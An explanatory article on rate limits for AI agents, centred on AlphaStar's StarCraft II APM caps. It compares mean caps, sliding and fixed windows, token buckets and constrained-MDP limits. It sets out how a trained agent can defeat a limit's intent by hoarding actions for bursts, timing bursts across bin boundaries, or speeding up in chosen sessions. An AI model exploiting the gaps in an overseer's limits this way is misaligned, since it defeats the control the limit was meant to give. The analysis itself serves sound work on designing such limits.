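# Average-rate caps and burst limits on the speed of AI agents

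## How an agent's speed is counted

An action-rate limit caps how many commands an AI agent may issue in a given time. Researchers use such limits when a program competes with people in real time, since a computer can send commands far faster than a hand can and might win on speed alone. Usually they want the agent to act no faster than a person, but it is much less obvious what number to set. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) estimates that a very fast player of the strategy game StarCraft II makes well over 300 actions per minute for several minutes, with five-second stretches above 600 actions per minute. Either figure could be used as "human speed", though they differ by a factor of about two.

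The best documented attempt at such a rule concerns AlphaStar, the program with which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, beat professional StarCraft II players in December 2018. The result is old for AI, but its published speed data are still the fullest available. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which describes the system and its limits, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universally accepted notion of fairness for real-time matches between humans and computers, and say they set their limits in consultation with professional players and with Blizzard, the game's maker. They imposed limits because Blizzard designed the game around what human hands can do, so removing the limits would change the nature of the game. Choi (2020), one of the paper's lead authors, makes a similar point in his master's thesis, *AlphaStar*,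 where he argues that at one microsecond per move, chess becomes a problem of program optimisation with hardly any planning.

### StarCraft II and the value of speed

In a standard game of StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a dozen workers. The workers gather resources, which pay for buildings, research and an army. A player who has no buildings left loses. Both players give orders continuously in real time, for about ten minutes in a typical game, and each sees only what is near their own units and buildings. Players call managing the economy *macro* and precisely controlling individual units in combat *micro*.

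Production and combat both reward speed, but combat rewards it more. Every new worker or soldier needs an order, and giving it three seconds late leaves a building idle for three seconds. These delays add up over a game, but a late order to train a worker still brings most of the benefit of a prompt one. A late order in combat is often useless, because a battle can turn within seconds. Each unit can also be told separately which enemy to shoot first, where to stand and when to use a special ability. Korzekwa notes that a player with the weaker army can often come out ahead by controlling it better. He adds that simple bots have for years steered dozens of units individually in combat, doing things no human can, even though these bots could never win a match against a highly skilled human.

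Each additional unit a player controls individually takes more actions, so a fast enough player can keep using extra speed in a battle long after the economy has all the orders it needs. Weber (2011), in *APM is not everything in StarCraft*, pointed out that players of the first StarCraft who put too much into this individual control, known as micro, risked falling behind economically. An agent with no speed limit would not have to choose between micro and the economy.

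### One stretch of play, several speeds

The usual measure of speed is *actions per minute* (APM), where an *action* is one command from a player or an agent. According to the *Actions per Minute* page on Liquipedia, an encyclopedia that StarCraft players maintain, there is no standard algorithm for calculating APM, and players argue about what the figures mean.

StarCraft II's own meter gives commands different weights. An order with a target, such as moving, attacking or placing a building, counts as two actions. Orders without a target, such as training a soldier, count as one, as do right-clicks, unit selections and recalls of a control group (units or buildings the player has assigned to a key). Camera movements are not counted. The table applies these weights to an invented minute of play.

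| Type of command | Commands issued | Actions on the game's meter |
|---|---|---|
| Selections and control-group recalls | 50 | 50 |
| Orders with a target | 40 | 80 |
| Orders without a target | 30 | 30 |
| Right-clicks | 10 | 10 |
| Camera movements | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 160 | 170 |

The two totals nearly agree here only because the doubled orders happen to offset the uncounted camera movements. A hundred attack orders in battle count as 200 actions, while a hundred training orders at the base count as 100.

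The comparison is even less reliable for an agent such as AlphaStar, which does not click. DeepMind's limit counts *agent actions*, each of which specifies the type of command, the units that are to carry it out and the target. A person would select the units and then give the order, which the game's meter would count as one action for the selection and two for the order. The meter records *game-counted actions*, and no fixed rate converts one kind into the other. Depending on its type, a single agent action may add zero, one or two to the game's count, and AlphaStar could also choose to send a command several times. Vinyals and colleagues call the conversion "non-trivial". An agent could therefore stay within a limit of 200 agent actions a minute while the game displayed 400 APM.

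The December 2018 version of AlphaStar also needed fewer actions than people do to gather information. It received a list of all visible units with their attributes, so it never had to select a unit to check its damage.

Human figures for actions per minute (APM) are also distorted, because players send many commands that do nothing. Korzekwa went through the second game between AlphaStar and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the two professionals it beat, and found that MaNa reached his highest speeds early on, while switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. Korzekwa does not know why MaNa did this, but he may have been warming up his fingers or watching two things at once. Korzekwa then added unnecessary commands to his own play in a match against the game's built-in AI and averaged 130 APM, compared with 50 in an ordinary match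 earlier the same day. The two matches went about equally well. This shows little more than how easily a player can raise APM, since Korzekwa played only one game of each kind, describes himself as a weak player, and let the extra commands lapse during combat. Altered keyboard settings can raise APM even further, since they can make a held key repeat more than 100 times a second, or over 6,000 APM.

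*Effective actions per minute*, or EPM, is an attempt to remove this padding by counting only the commands that the software does not class as redundant. StarCraft II discards commands without effect, such as redundant selections, so if 20 of the selections in the table changed nothing, that minute would come to 150 EPM. Deciding what is redundant takes judgement, though. For the first StarCraft, a tool called bwRepInfo rejected, among other things, orders that the player could not afford, selections with no command after them, and repeated orders to the same spot. Liquipedia objects that repeated orders help on a poor connection, where a single click may get lost, and that the filter favours some strategies over others. Constant clicking to keep flying units bunched together counts as effective, while similar clicking to move a large ground army through a lagging game may not. A selection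 with no command after it may also be a player checking on a building, which is one possible reading of what MaNa was doing.

EPM also gives a rough click and an exact one the same weight, a gap that matters more for agents than for people. DeepMind acknowledged in *AlphaStar* (2019), its announcement of the program, that the agent's actions "may be more precise" than a professional's.

All of this affects the choice of *reference human*, the person or group whose behaviour determines the number in the limit. DeepMind's announcement put MaNa's average at 390 APM and that of the other professional, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, at 678. DeepMind later clarified that TLO's figure was high because of his rapid-fire keys and control-group setup, so a limit based on his APM would in large part have reflected his keyboard settings rather than his speed.

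An APM figure also depends on the period over which it is averaged. In that second game, by Korzekwa's count, MaNa averaged 270 APM over the whole match and 615 over his fastest five seconds. If a player holds a steady 200 APM through a ten-minute game except for one five-second stretch of 50 actions, the rate is 600 APM over those five seconds, about 233 over a minute that contains them, and about 203 over the whole game. A stretch like this, in which the rate is far above the session's mean, is a *burst*, and it barely changes the whole-game average.

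Tools that measure speed average it over different periods. For the first StarCraft, programs that analysed recordings averaged over the whole game, while most live displays used sixty-second intervals. StarCraft II's replay screen can show both the average since the start and the average over the last five seconds.

A whole-game average depends on when the clock starts and how fast it runs. Both of the main analysis tools for the first StarCraft ignored the opening 150 seconds. Sc2gears' *APM types* explains that a StarCraft II tool leaves out the first 90 seconds by default and stops at the player's last action, so the APM of someone who quits at four and a half minutes is calculated over three minutes. Such cut-offs can remove much of the early padding in games like MaNa's.

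At full speed, StarCraft II runs about 1.4 times as fast as its nominal time, so 280 actions in a real minute would count as 200 in a nominal minute. The figures the game displays now always use real time, according to Liquipedia's *Game Speed*. Older figures may use nominal time.

### The time-step and the limiter

StarCraft II updates its game world in *time-steps* of about 45 milliseconds, or roughly 22 a second, and fills in the frames between them so that motion looks continuous. An agent that sent one command at every time-step would issue about 1,330 a minute. Some earlier bots issued tens of thousands a minute by giving separate orders to many units.

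With each action, AlphaStar also chose how many time-steps to wait before it next observed the game. In the version that Vinyals and colleagues describe, this wait averaged 370 milliseconds. AlphaStar first learned how long to wait from recordings of human games, and further training towards winning then adjusted the waits. This process does not guarantee a human pace at any given moment, since the average can include many much shorter waits.

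A monitoring layer between the agent and the game, the *limiter*, therefore enforced the hard limit. Each time the agent issued an action, the limiter checked how many it had already let through in the current period. If the total was under the limit, the action went on to the game, and if not, the limiter dropped it. The limiter did not queue dropped actions, so an agent that used up its allowance on trivial commands could be unable to act when something important happened. Vinyals and colleagues describe the result as an "action economy" in which the agent has to set priorities.

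### AlphaStar from 2018 to 2019

DeepMind held the first matches in private. AlphaStar beat TLO, who was not playing his usual faction, by five games to none on 12 December 2018, and beat MaNa by the same score a week later. DeepMind published the results on 24 January 2019, and on the same day MaNa won a live game against a newer prototype that had to move a camera around the map as people do. In July 2019 DeepMind and Blizzard announced that a revised AlphaStar would play anonymously on the European ladder, the game's public ranking system, against people who had opted in. On 30 October, when the paper appeared in *Nature*, DeepMind (2019) announced that AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

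AlphaStar was never limited by a *mean cap* alone, which restricts total actions divided by total time over a whole session. In the December matches, the limiter capped agent actions over several periods at once, from five seconds up to a minute, and the version in the *Nature* paper could execute at most 22 non-duplicate actions in five seconds. But DeepMind publicized the mean. Its January announcement gave AlphaStar's average as around 280 APM, "significantly lower than the professional players", and did not mention the limiter. No rule had set that average at 280. DeepMind attributed it in part to the agent's early training on human games, which had taught it to play at a roughly human rate. On 29 January, five days after publication, the company added a note under its chart that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM were sometimes higher than those of both players.

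## What each kind of limit permits

Suppose DeepMind had turned AlphaStar's average of 280 APM into a rule. Write N(s,t] for the number of actions an agent takes after time s and up to time t, and let the session run from 0 to T. A mean cap of m actions per minute then requires

N(0,T] ≤ mT.

In a ten-minute game, an average cap of 280 actions per minute allows 2,800 actions. The cap limits only the total, so the agent may spread those actions evenly or crowd most of them into a few battles.

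To work out how much fast play this leaves room for, suppose the agent has just two speeds, a quiet rate b and a burst rate B, and that it bursts for a fraction f of the session. Its mean rate is fB + (1 − f)b. If it uses up the whole cap, this mean equals m, and solving for f gives

f = (m − b)/(B − b).

With an average cap of m = 280 APM, a quiet rate of b = 30 and a burst rate of B = 1,000, the agent can burst for a fraction f = 250/970, or 26%, of the session. In a ten-minute game, it could play at 1,000 APM for about two minutes and 35 seconds and would perform 92% of its actions in that time. A busier agent with a quiet rate of 150 APM could still burst for 15% of the game, or about a minute and a half. If a game's battles take less time than this, the cap does not slow the agent in battle.

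A limiter would have trouble enforcing this rule during play, because nobody knows T until one side has won. DeepMind could have checked the total afterwards, but then nothing would have restrained the agent during the game. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper on training agents under limits on accumulated cost, treats a limit on the final total as a series of limits on the running total. The early limits are so loose that the process is "effectively unconstrained until the last time step".

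The cap can instead apply to the running mean, so that N(0,t] ≤ mt at every moment t. This prevents a burst in the first seconds but does little to prevent one later, because unused actions accumulate. An agent that averaged 30 APM for eight minutes under a running cap of 280 APM would have 2,000 unused actions. It could then send one command at every 45-millisecond time-step, or 1,333 a minute, for nearly two minutes before reaching the cap.

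### Why an agent would save its actions

An agent trained to win has a reason to use this freedom. For a session divided into moments, let v_i(n_i) be the value of taking n_i actions in moment i, and assume each further action in a moment is worth no more than the one before. The agent's goal is to maximize the sum of the v_i(n_i) while keeping the sum of the n_i within its total budget K, which here is mT.

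The standard method is to put a price λ on every action and raise it until the agent's spending just fits the budget. The agent takes another action in moment i whenever

v_i(n_i + 1) − v_i(n_i) > λ.

The same λ applies throughout the session. If the agent took an action worth 2 points at one moment and passed up an action worth 5 points at another, it could take the second instead of the first and gain 3 points without changing its total number of actions. At the optimum no such swap remains, so the agent has taken every action worth more than λ and none worth less.

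In a hypothetical ten-minute game with nine quiet minutes and one minute of battle, a mean cap of 200 APM allows an agent 2,000 actions. In each quiet minute, the first 50 actions are worth 10 points each, the next 150 are worth 2 points each, and any others are worth nothing. Every action in the battle is worth 5 points, and the agent can perform at most 1,333 actions in a minute. To score the most points, the agent uses 450 actions on the 10-point actions in the quiet minutes, 1,333 on the battle, and the remaining 217 on 2-point actions. It therefore plays at about 74 APM in the quiet minutes and 1,333 APM in the battle, for a mean of 200 APM.

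If a limit of 200 actions in each separate minute replaces the mean cap, the agent can still average 200 APM, but it can no longer move actions from quiet minutes to the battle. It makes 200 actions in every minute, even though one more action in the battle would bring 5 points and the least useful actions in quiet minutes bring only 2. Each minute therefore has its own threshold, 5 points in the battle and no more than 2 elsewhere. The agent's total score falls from 11,599 points to 8,200.

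The example makes the agent's task easier by assuming it knows in advance when the battle will come. In a real game it would have to guess, and weigh each action against the expected loss from having one fewer for the rest of the game. That expected loss rises when the budget runs low and falls as the end approaches with actions to spare. An uncertain agent may hold back a reserve that it never uses. The argument also assumes that extra actions in battle remain useful at high rates. An agent that gained nothing beyond 300 APM in a fight would not go faster under any cap, but in a StarCraft battle extra actions remain useful well above that rate.

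Training may also fail to reach the optimum, or may push the agent away from it. Vinyals and colleagues penalised AlphaStar during training whenever its action probabilities departed from those it had learned from human games. This penalty makes human-like timing more likely, but training can still favour bursting if it wins enough games to outweigh the penalty. We can therefore predict from the threshold argument which way training pushes an agent under a mean cap, but not how far a particular agent will go.

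### Fixed and sliding windows

A window limit allows at most n actions in a period of length w. There are two ways to place the periods. With *fixed bins*, the limiter cuts the session into consecutive blocks and requires

N((k − 1)w, kw] ≤ n for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

With a *sliding window*, it requires

N(t − w, t] ≤ n for every t.

Web server operators face the same choice when they limit how often a program may send requests. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, describes caps such as ten requests per second as the usual practice. An earlier version, *RateLimit Fields for HTTP* (2021), gives the example of a quota of 100 units per minute and adds that a quota "does not imply any specific distribution of quota-units over time", so a client may use all 100 in the first second.

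With fixed bins, a client can send a burst, wait for the reset and then send another, as *There is an IETF draft that aims to standardize RateLimit header* (2026) points out. The two bursts can also come back to back. For example, if the limit is 22 actions per five seconds, the figure for the *Nature* version of AlphaStar, an agent can wait through the first four seconds of a bin, send 22 actions in the last second, and send 22 more as soon as the next bin opens. At one action per time-step, each burst takes 0.99 seconds, so the agent can send 44 actions in about two seconds without breaking the limit. Scrimba's *Sliding window algorithms*, a programming tutorial, gives the general result that a period crossing the boundary between two bins can contain twice the limit.

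The agent then has to wait about four seconds for its next allowance. In StarCraft this wait may matter little, since the attacking side partly controls when a fight begins. An agent would have to learn where the boundaries fall to use them deliberately, but one that hadn't would still sometimes fight across a boundary by chance.

A sliding window removes the effect. The limiter stores the time of every action it allows, and when a new action arrives, it counts those stored from the preceding five seconds. After 22 actions in one second, the agent must wait until the earliest of them is five seconds old. The *Nature* paper's wording, "per five second window", fits both fixed bins and a sliding window, although the two differ by a factor of two in the worst case.

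A sliding window still gives the agent some reason to save actions. Each action uses up room in every window that covers it, so what the agent gives up by acting at time t is the total value of the room used in all the windows containing t. The agent can usefully save only as far ahead as the window's length. With a five-second window, an agent that expects a fight in three seconds should avoid trivial actions now, but saving for a fight four minutes away is pointless because unused allowance expires after five seconds. Within the window, the agent can space its actions however it likes, so a limit of 50 actions in five seconds permits all 50 in 2.25 seconds, at 1,333 APM.

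Shortening the window prevents this but creates a problem that network engineers had already met. Berger, Eckberg and colleagues (1990), who compared ways of monitoring data traffic, noted that a monitor with very few false alarms and a very small margin has to average over long intervals, which makes it slow to respond. For action limits, a false alarm would be a dropped action from an agent whose underlying rate was acceptable. An agent that averages 200 actions a minute will still act unevenly from one second to the next. A limit of exactly four actions per second would cut off many of its ordinary small clusters, so the designer has to raise the limit or lengthen the window.

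*Nested windows* avoid staking everything on one length. With lengths w_1, w_2 and so on, and a number n_i for each, they require

N(t − w_i, t] ≤ n_i for every i and every t.

The limiter in AlphaStar's December 2018 matches allowed 50 agent actions per five seconds, 100 per 15 seconds, 160 per 30 seconds and 300 per minute. These limits are equivalent to 600, 400, 320 and 300 APM. A limit over a longer window restricts the agent further only if its rate is lower. An agent limited to 50 actions in any five seconds can never exceed 150 in 15 seconds, so a second limit of 150 per 15 seconds would have no effect.

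If these windows slide, an agent that has been inactive can take 50 actions in the first 2.25 seconds of a battle and another 50 from the fifth second on, reaching 100 after a little over seven seconds. The 15-second limit then prevents it from acting until the fifteenth second. After that it has 60 more actions until the thirtieth second and, if it uses them all, 140 for the rest of the minute. It can therefore fight very fast for a few seconds, but must then act more slowly within the same minute.

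### Token buckets and minimum gaps

A *token bucket* produces a similar effect with two numbers. The bucket holds up to σ tokens and refills at a steady rate ρ. Each action uses one token, and when there is none the limiter drops the action. Starting from a full bucket, the agent can spend everything it has saved plus whatever arrives while it is spending. Over any period from s to t, therefore,

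N(s,t] ≤ σ + ρ(t − s).

The rule comes from the study of data networks. In *On Bounds on Cumulative Teletraffic Using Min-Plus Convolution*, Borys (2012) credits two 1991 papers by R. L. Cruz with starting network calculus, which derives guaranteed bounds on delays and queues from limits of this form. If the largest burst that can reach a switch is known, the switch can set aside enough memory for it.

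The same inequality also offers a way to measure play that nobody has limited. Cruz (1995), in *Quality of Service Guarantees in Virtual Circuit Switched Networks*, defines a "virtual backlog" W for traffic in short time slots. If R is the number of arrivals in a slot and ρ is now the permitted amount per slot, the backlog after the slot is

W_new = max(W_old + R − ρ, 0).

W grows when arrivals exceed the steady allowance and shrinks when they fall below it. The traffic obeys the bucket rule exactly when W never exceeds the bucket size σ, so the highest W in a recording is the size of the smallest bucket that would have let everything through.

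In the earlier example, a player holds a steady 200 APM with one five-second burst of 50 actions. If ρ is 200 per minute, the allowance covers about 17 actions during the burst, so the backlog grows by about 33. If the player goes straight back to 200 APM, the backlog never drains, and a second burst of the same size would raise it to about 67. A player who slows to 100 APM for 20 seconds after the burst clears the backlog completely. A bucket of about 35 tokens would let the player who slows down burst repeatedly, but would drop many of the other player's actions in the second burst.

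Engineers also describe the token bucket as a *leaky bucket*, which fills with each arrival, drains steadily and enforces the same bound. Castelli, Forcina and Tonietti (1992) compared the leaky bucket with fixed bins for policing the peak rate of a source on a data network, and found that the leaky bucket allowed tighter control. But their source sent at a constant rate, and only random delays made its traffic irregular. An agent that times its own bursts would be harder to control with fixed bins, because it could make its bursts straddle the boundaries between bins.

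A cap on the running mean is a token bucket that starts empty and has no maximum size. Limiting the bucket's size prevents an agent from saving up tokens during eight quiet minutes and then using them to run at full speed for two minutes.

The *minimum gap* lies at the opposite extreme, since it permits no saving. If t_k is the time of the k-th action, the rule is

t_(k+1) − t_k ≥ g.

A minimum gap of length g between actions is the same as a sliding window of length g that allows one action. The agent must wait g after each action, however long it was idle beforehand. An average pause, such as AlphaStar's 370 milliseconds between observations, does not set a minimum for each pause.

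A minimum gap between actions fits human play poorly because people speed up and slow down. MaNa averaged 270 APM overall and 615 in his fastest five seconds, when the average gap between his actions was 98 milliseconds. A longer minimum gap would rule out that burst, while a minimum of 98 milliseconds would let an agent play at 615 APM for the whole match. A mean cap of 270 APM holds the agent to MaNa's average but allows 1,333 APM in a fight.

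A token bucket can match both of MaNa's figures. With ρ at 270 per minute, the allowance for five seconds is 22.5 actions. MaNa made about 51, so a bucket of 29 tokens is just large enough. Whether the bucket would have allowed his whole game depends on his speed over intermediate lengths of time, such as his fastest 20 seconds, and a designer might need further buckets or windows to fit those. Even then, the rule would limit only how many actions an agent may take over each length of time, not how often it reaches that maximum. *Distribution-level limits* restrict how often an agent acts that fast, for example by capping the share of five-second periods above a given rate.

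### The limits compared

The next table gives the most actions an agent could fit into a single stretch of play under several rules. It assumes that windows slide and that the agent takes at most one action per 45-millisecond time-step. The token bucket holds 20 tokens and refills at 200 per minute. The minimum gap is 227 milliseconds, which spreads 22 actions evenly over five seconds.

| Limit | 1 second | 5 seconds | 60 seconds | 10 minutes |
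|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, apart from the time-step | 22 | 111 | 1,333 | 13,333 |
| Mean cap of 200 APM over 10 minutes | 22 | 111 | 1,333 | 2,000 |
| Nested windows: 50 per 5 s, 100 per 15 s, 160 per 30 s, 300 per 60 s | 22 | 50 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Token bucket: 20 tokens, 200 per minute | 22 | 36 | 220 | 2,020 |
| Window of 22 per 5 s | 22 | 22 | about 264 | about 2,640 |
| Minimum gap of 227 ms | 4 or 5 | about 22 | about 264 | about 2,640 |

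The mean cap allows the smallest ten-minute total and the largest bursts. Over any period up to a minute, it permits as many actions as having no limit, and an agent could run at full speed for 90 seconds before using up its 2,000 actions. The nested windows allow 50% more actions than the mean cap over ten minutes, but less than half as many in five seconds and less than a quarter as many in a minute. Someone who compared only the ten-minute averages would rank the mean cap as the strictest rule in the table.

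A mean cap of 300 APM would allow the same total as the nested windows, but no reasonable mean cap would control bursts. An agent could save all its actions for one burst, so limiting a five-second burst to 50 actions would require a mean cap of 5 APM over ten minutes. Longer games allow longer bursts under a mean cap. A cap of 200 APM gives the agent 4,000 actions in a 20-minute game, enough for three minutes at full speed, while the window limits allow the same five-second burst however long the game lasts.

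The limits in the last two rows allow the same total number of actions over any long period, but in the first second the window permits all 22 actions and the gap permits four or five. This difference could matter a lot when the agent has to pull a wounded unit out of a fight.

The figures for the minimum gap are slightly too high for StarCraft, where an agent can act only at whole time-steps. Five steps take 225 milliseconds, just short of the required 227, so the agent would have to wait for the sixth, at 270 milliseconds, and could take only about 222 actions a minute. A designer who wanted 264 actions a minute would set the gap at five steps. All the counts are of the agent's actions, not of actions as the game counts them.

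Both kinds of limit can apply at once. An agent could, for example, be limited to 22 actions per five-second window and a mean of 200 APM, which allows 2,000 actions in ten minutes. In the threshold argument, it would then weigh each action in battle against both the game's total and the room left in the current window. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) discuss similar problems in radio transmission, where the designer minimises delay under limits on both average and peak power. Sending at the highest possible power gives a message the best chance of getting through and so keeps delays short. A limit on the average alone would let the transmitter use enormous power for its most urgent messages.

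### Averages over many sessions

A mean cap at least applies to each session. A looser rule would limit only the *expected* number of actions, meaning the average over all the sessions an agent might play:

E[N(0,T]] ≤ mT.

Researchers study rules of this form as *constrained Markov decision processes*. A Markov decision process models an agent that chooses actions, with partly random results, to move between states and collect rewards. The constrained version adds a cost and limits its expected total. For a speed limit, each action would have a cost of one unit.

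Such a rule lets an agent play whole sessions at any speed. With m at 200, an agent could play one game in ten at 1,333 APM and the other nine at 74. It would play fast in the games where speed was most likely to change the result, perhaps against its strongest opponents, and the limit would not protect a person who met it in one of those games. Any assurance based on a developer's average over a series of matches has the same weakness.

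With an expected limit, the argument for a single price also applies to games whose course is uncertain. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, attached a price to the cost in such problems and proved that, under certain conditions, this leaves no duality gap, meaning that the priced problem has the same optimal value as the original. The same price can therefore apply in every session and at every moment within it.

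The best policy may need some randomness to use up the budget exactly. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes that an optimal policy without randomness may not exist. But the amount needed can be small. According to *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, which deals with problems where later rewards count for less, an optimal policy under M constraints needs at most M more actions than a policy without randomness. With a single limit, the agent could make a fixed choice in every state except one, where it would choose at random between two options.

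A limit on an agent's expected speed can also make its choices depend on games that never took place. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that limits on expected frequencies can lead to a unique optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle, which holds that the rest of an optimal plan should be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. For example, an agent halfway through a very fast game might keep up its pace because slower play in other possible games keeps the average within the limit. The paper finds that limits on each actual run do not have this defect.

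*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) compares the expected limit with two stricter ones, one that the total must satisfy in every possible run and another that the running total must satisfy at every step. For a fixed budget of actions, the two stricter limits are equivalent, because a count of actions never goes down. A rule that allows some failures falls between these and the expected limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes constraints of this kind, under which the probability of exceeding a threshold must stay below a chosen level. If that level were 5%, an agent could exceed the threshold in nearly one session in twenty, and the rule would not limit by how much.

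If a mean cap must hold in every session, an agent would need a count of its remaining budget, or a memory of its past actions, to save for a late battle without running out. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two options. Going left earns a reward and uses one unit of a limited budget, while going right ends the episode. The best policy goes left until the budget is gone and then goes right. An agent that sees only its current state cannot follow this policy, because the state looks the same each time. If it ever goes left, it risks going left too often, so its only safe policy is to go right at once, which earns the least. The paper solves this by giving the agent a counter of its remaining budget.

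They add that common methods for expected limits typically guarantee compliance only in the long run and may allow an unbounded number of violations during training. A limiter like AlphaStar's prevents these violations, whatever the agent has learned.

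## The view that human averages are enough

When DeepMind announced AlphaStar in January 2019, it compared the agent's average of about 280 actions per minute (APM) with the averages of two professionals, MaNa (390) and TLO (678). AlphaStar took 350 milliseconds on average to respond to what it observed, and it switched its attention between parts of the game about 30 times a minute, roughly as often as the professionals did. DeepMind attributed AlphaStar's wins to better decisions in combat and the economy "rather than superior click-rate, faster reaction times, or the raw interface". The raw interface fed unit data directly to AlphaStar, so it didn't have to move a camera.

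MaNa acted about 40% more often than AlphaStar and still lost all five games, so it seems AlphaStar can't have won by clicking faster. Some of the press accepted this reasoning. In *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1*, Rock Paper Shotgun took the averages to mean that AlphaStar had not relied on superhuman speed, although the site thought superhuman precision would undermine the claim that AlphaStar had out-thought its opponents.

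### The limits behind the average

In a Reddit Q&A the day after the broadcast, Oriol Vinyals, lead author on the later *Nature* paper, described the four nested limits used in the matches, from 600 APM over five seconds to 300 over a minute. He said the values came from human statistics and that DeepMind had consulted TLO and Blizzard.

Vinyals gave more detail in a 2019 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Oriol Vinyals*. He said DeepMind had looked at how many actions professionals take in periods of various lengths and picked cutoffs at the reasonably high end. He put a very good professional at 300 to 800 APM, and thought 300 precise actions a minute was probably realistic for a person but 800 was not. By that standard, AlphaStar's one-minute limit matched what a person can do precisely, while its five-second limit allowed twice that rate.

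DeepMind compared AlphaStar's speed with people's by the mean over whole matches, and limited AlphaStar's speed by averages over shorter periods. Both methods assume that if an agent's average over some period is human, it doesn't much matter how the agent distributes its actions within that period.

### The case for averages

An average over a whole match is easy to check. DeepMind released the replays of all 11 games, so anyone could count the actions and divide by the playing time. Small disagreements about what to count barely affect it. If two analysts differ over 20 commands in a ten-minute game, their averages differ by 2 APM, but the same 20 commands would change a five-second figure by 240 APM. A peak also depends entirely on one moment in the match, which may have been unusual.

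A limit on the average also forces an agent to prioritize, because it can no longer control every unit independently as earlier bots did. Giving 20 soldiers a separate order every second would take 1,200 actions a minute, four times what AlphaStar's one-minute limit allowed, so AlphaStar had to order units in groups or leave most of them alone most of the time. Vinyals said on Reddit that early agents trained with very low actions per minute did no micro, the close control of individual units. That might suit someone who wants to test strategy rather than dexterity, but an agent that never controls its units individually doesn't play like a professional.

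People also act in bursts, as MaNa did in the second game, so a rule that held an agent to his average at every moment would forbid speeds that he reached himself. DeepMind's limits allowed for such bursts by setting the maximum rate over five seconds at twice the maximum over a minute.

A former semi-professional player took this argument further in a comment on Korzekwa's article. He argued that professionals can already click fast enough to control units individually, as their rapid switching between control groups shows, but that the time they need to work out the right move limits them. On this view, AlphaStar's bursts are fair because they show quick thinking, which is also what separates professionals from amateurs. But rapid switching between control groups is weak evidence that professionals could control individual units as quickly, because switching takes only a few familiar keys,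 while directing a unit in battle often takes an exact click on a moving target.

The last argument for averages is that many of AlphaStar's actions achieved nothing. It had learned from human replays and picked up human habits, such as ordering units to the same place several times. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Vinyals gave the example of five actions in two seconds where one would have been enough. He had also agreed on Reddit with an observer who found AlphaStar's effective rate substantially lower than its APM.

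This may well be true of the average, but it shows little about speed in fights. An agent that wastes actions in quiet moments lowers its average effective rate without slowing down in fights. DeepMind's note of 29 January supports this, since DeepMind reported there that the agent's effective bursts were sometimes faster than the professionals'.

### The objections on Reddit

Several people replied to Vinyals that five seconds is a long time in a StarCraft battle. AlphaStar could use its whole allowance at the start of the period and then wait. One participant pointed out that 50 actions in one second, followed by four idle seconds, average 600 APM.

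AlphaStar could not have acted quite that fast, because it could take only one action per time-step and so needed about 2.25 seconds for all 50. David Silver, who answered questions alongside Vinyals, said the neural network took around 50 milliseconds to compute an action, slightly longer than one time-step. If AlphaStar had to finish each computation before starting the next, 50 actions would have taken at least 2.5 seconds.

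The objection still holds after this correction. Fifty actions in 2.5 seconds is still 1,200 APM, twice the stated limit, and the course of a battle can change in that time. The longer limits would have stopped AlphaStar from sustaining that rate, but not from reaching it in a short burst.

Other participants objected to the match average. One had seen AlphaStar regularly drop below 30 APM while it built up its economy and then exceed 1,000 in battle, and called DeepMind's emphasis on the mean deceptive. Others added that human players click a lot in quiet periods, to warm up or out of habit. The average therefore understates the agent's speed in battle and overstates how much useful work the human is doing.

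These two effects can produce a large gap in average APM between players who are equally fast in fights. Suppose two players each fight at 400 APM for two minutes of a ten-minute game and make 50 useful actions a minute for the other eight. One of them also makes 250 idle clicks a minute during those eight minutes. That player averages 320 APM and the other 120, although they did the same useful things at the same speed. If the player with the lower average fought at 1,000 APM instead, their average would rise only to 240, still below the other player's 320. AlphaStar's lower mean therefore doesn't rule out speed as a factor in its wins.

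One participant suggested adjusting the limit by the ratio of effective actions to all actions. If 60% of a professional's actions are effective and 90% of an agent's are, a professional at 300 APM and an agent at 200 APM both take 180 effective actions a minute, so the fair limit for the agent would be 200 APM. This would correct for idle clicking, but if both ratios are averages over a match, the agent could still save its actions for battles. Aleksi Pietikäinen soon argued against AlphaStar's bursts at greater length in a blog post.

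MaNa also took part in the session, and his account of the matches differed from DeepMind's. He said that AlphaStar had come out ahead in every game where the two sides had similar numbers of units, and that the games had involved few crucial decisions. He attributed its wins to its mechanics, meaning its control of units.

### What the game's meter explains

Viewers had seen AlphaStar's on-screen rate go far above 600 APM, and some reported about 1,500. When one of them asked what DeepMind was limiting, Vinyals replied that the limits applied to agent actions, while the game's meter counts some commands more than once.

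This explains much of the difference. Orders with a target count double, so 50 of them in five seconds would appear as 1,200 APM. A reading of 1,500 over five seconds would need further explanation. For example, AlphaStar may have fought across the boundary between two fixed bins, or the display may have averaged over a shorter period.

But the game's meter also counts people's targeted orders twice, and Vinyals did not say which count DeepMind used for its human statistics. If DeepMind took a human figure of 600 APM from the meter and applied it to agent actions, AlphaStar could have reached 1,200 APM on the same meter. If it first converted the human commands into agent actions, the limit was about as strict as it looked. Vinyals's reply explains the numbers on the screen, but not whether the limits matched human play.

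DeepMind did not specify in its announcement which actions it counted in the published average of 277 APM. If the figure counts agent actions, AlphaStar must have played close to its limit of 300 a minute nearly all the time. In a ten-minute game, a single minute at 30 APM would have lowered the highest possible average to 273. The long quiet stretches that critics described fit better with a figure from the game's meter, which would not be directly comparable with the limits.

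### TLO's 678 APM

TLO's average, which made AlphaStar look slow, was a poor basis for comparison. TLO was a top professional with the Zerg, one of the game's three factions, or "races", but he played Protoss in these games because AlphaStar could play only that race. DeepMind rated him at Grandmaster level with Protoss, which is very strong, but MaNa specialised in Protoss and was one of its ten best players. Even an accurate count of TLO's commands would have measured his speed with a race that was not his speciality.

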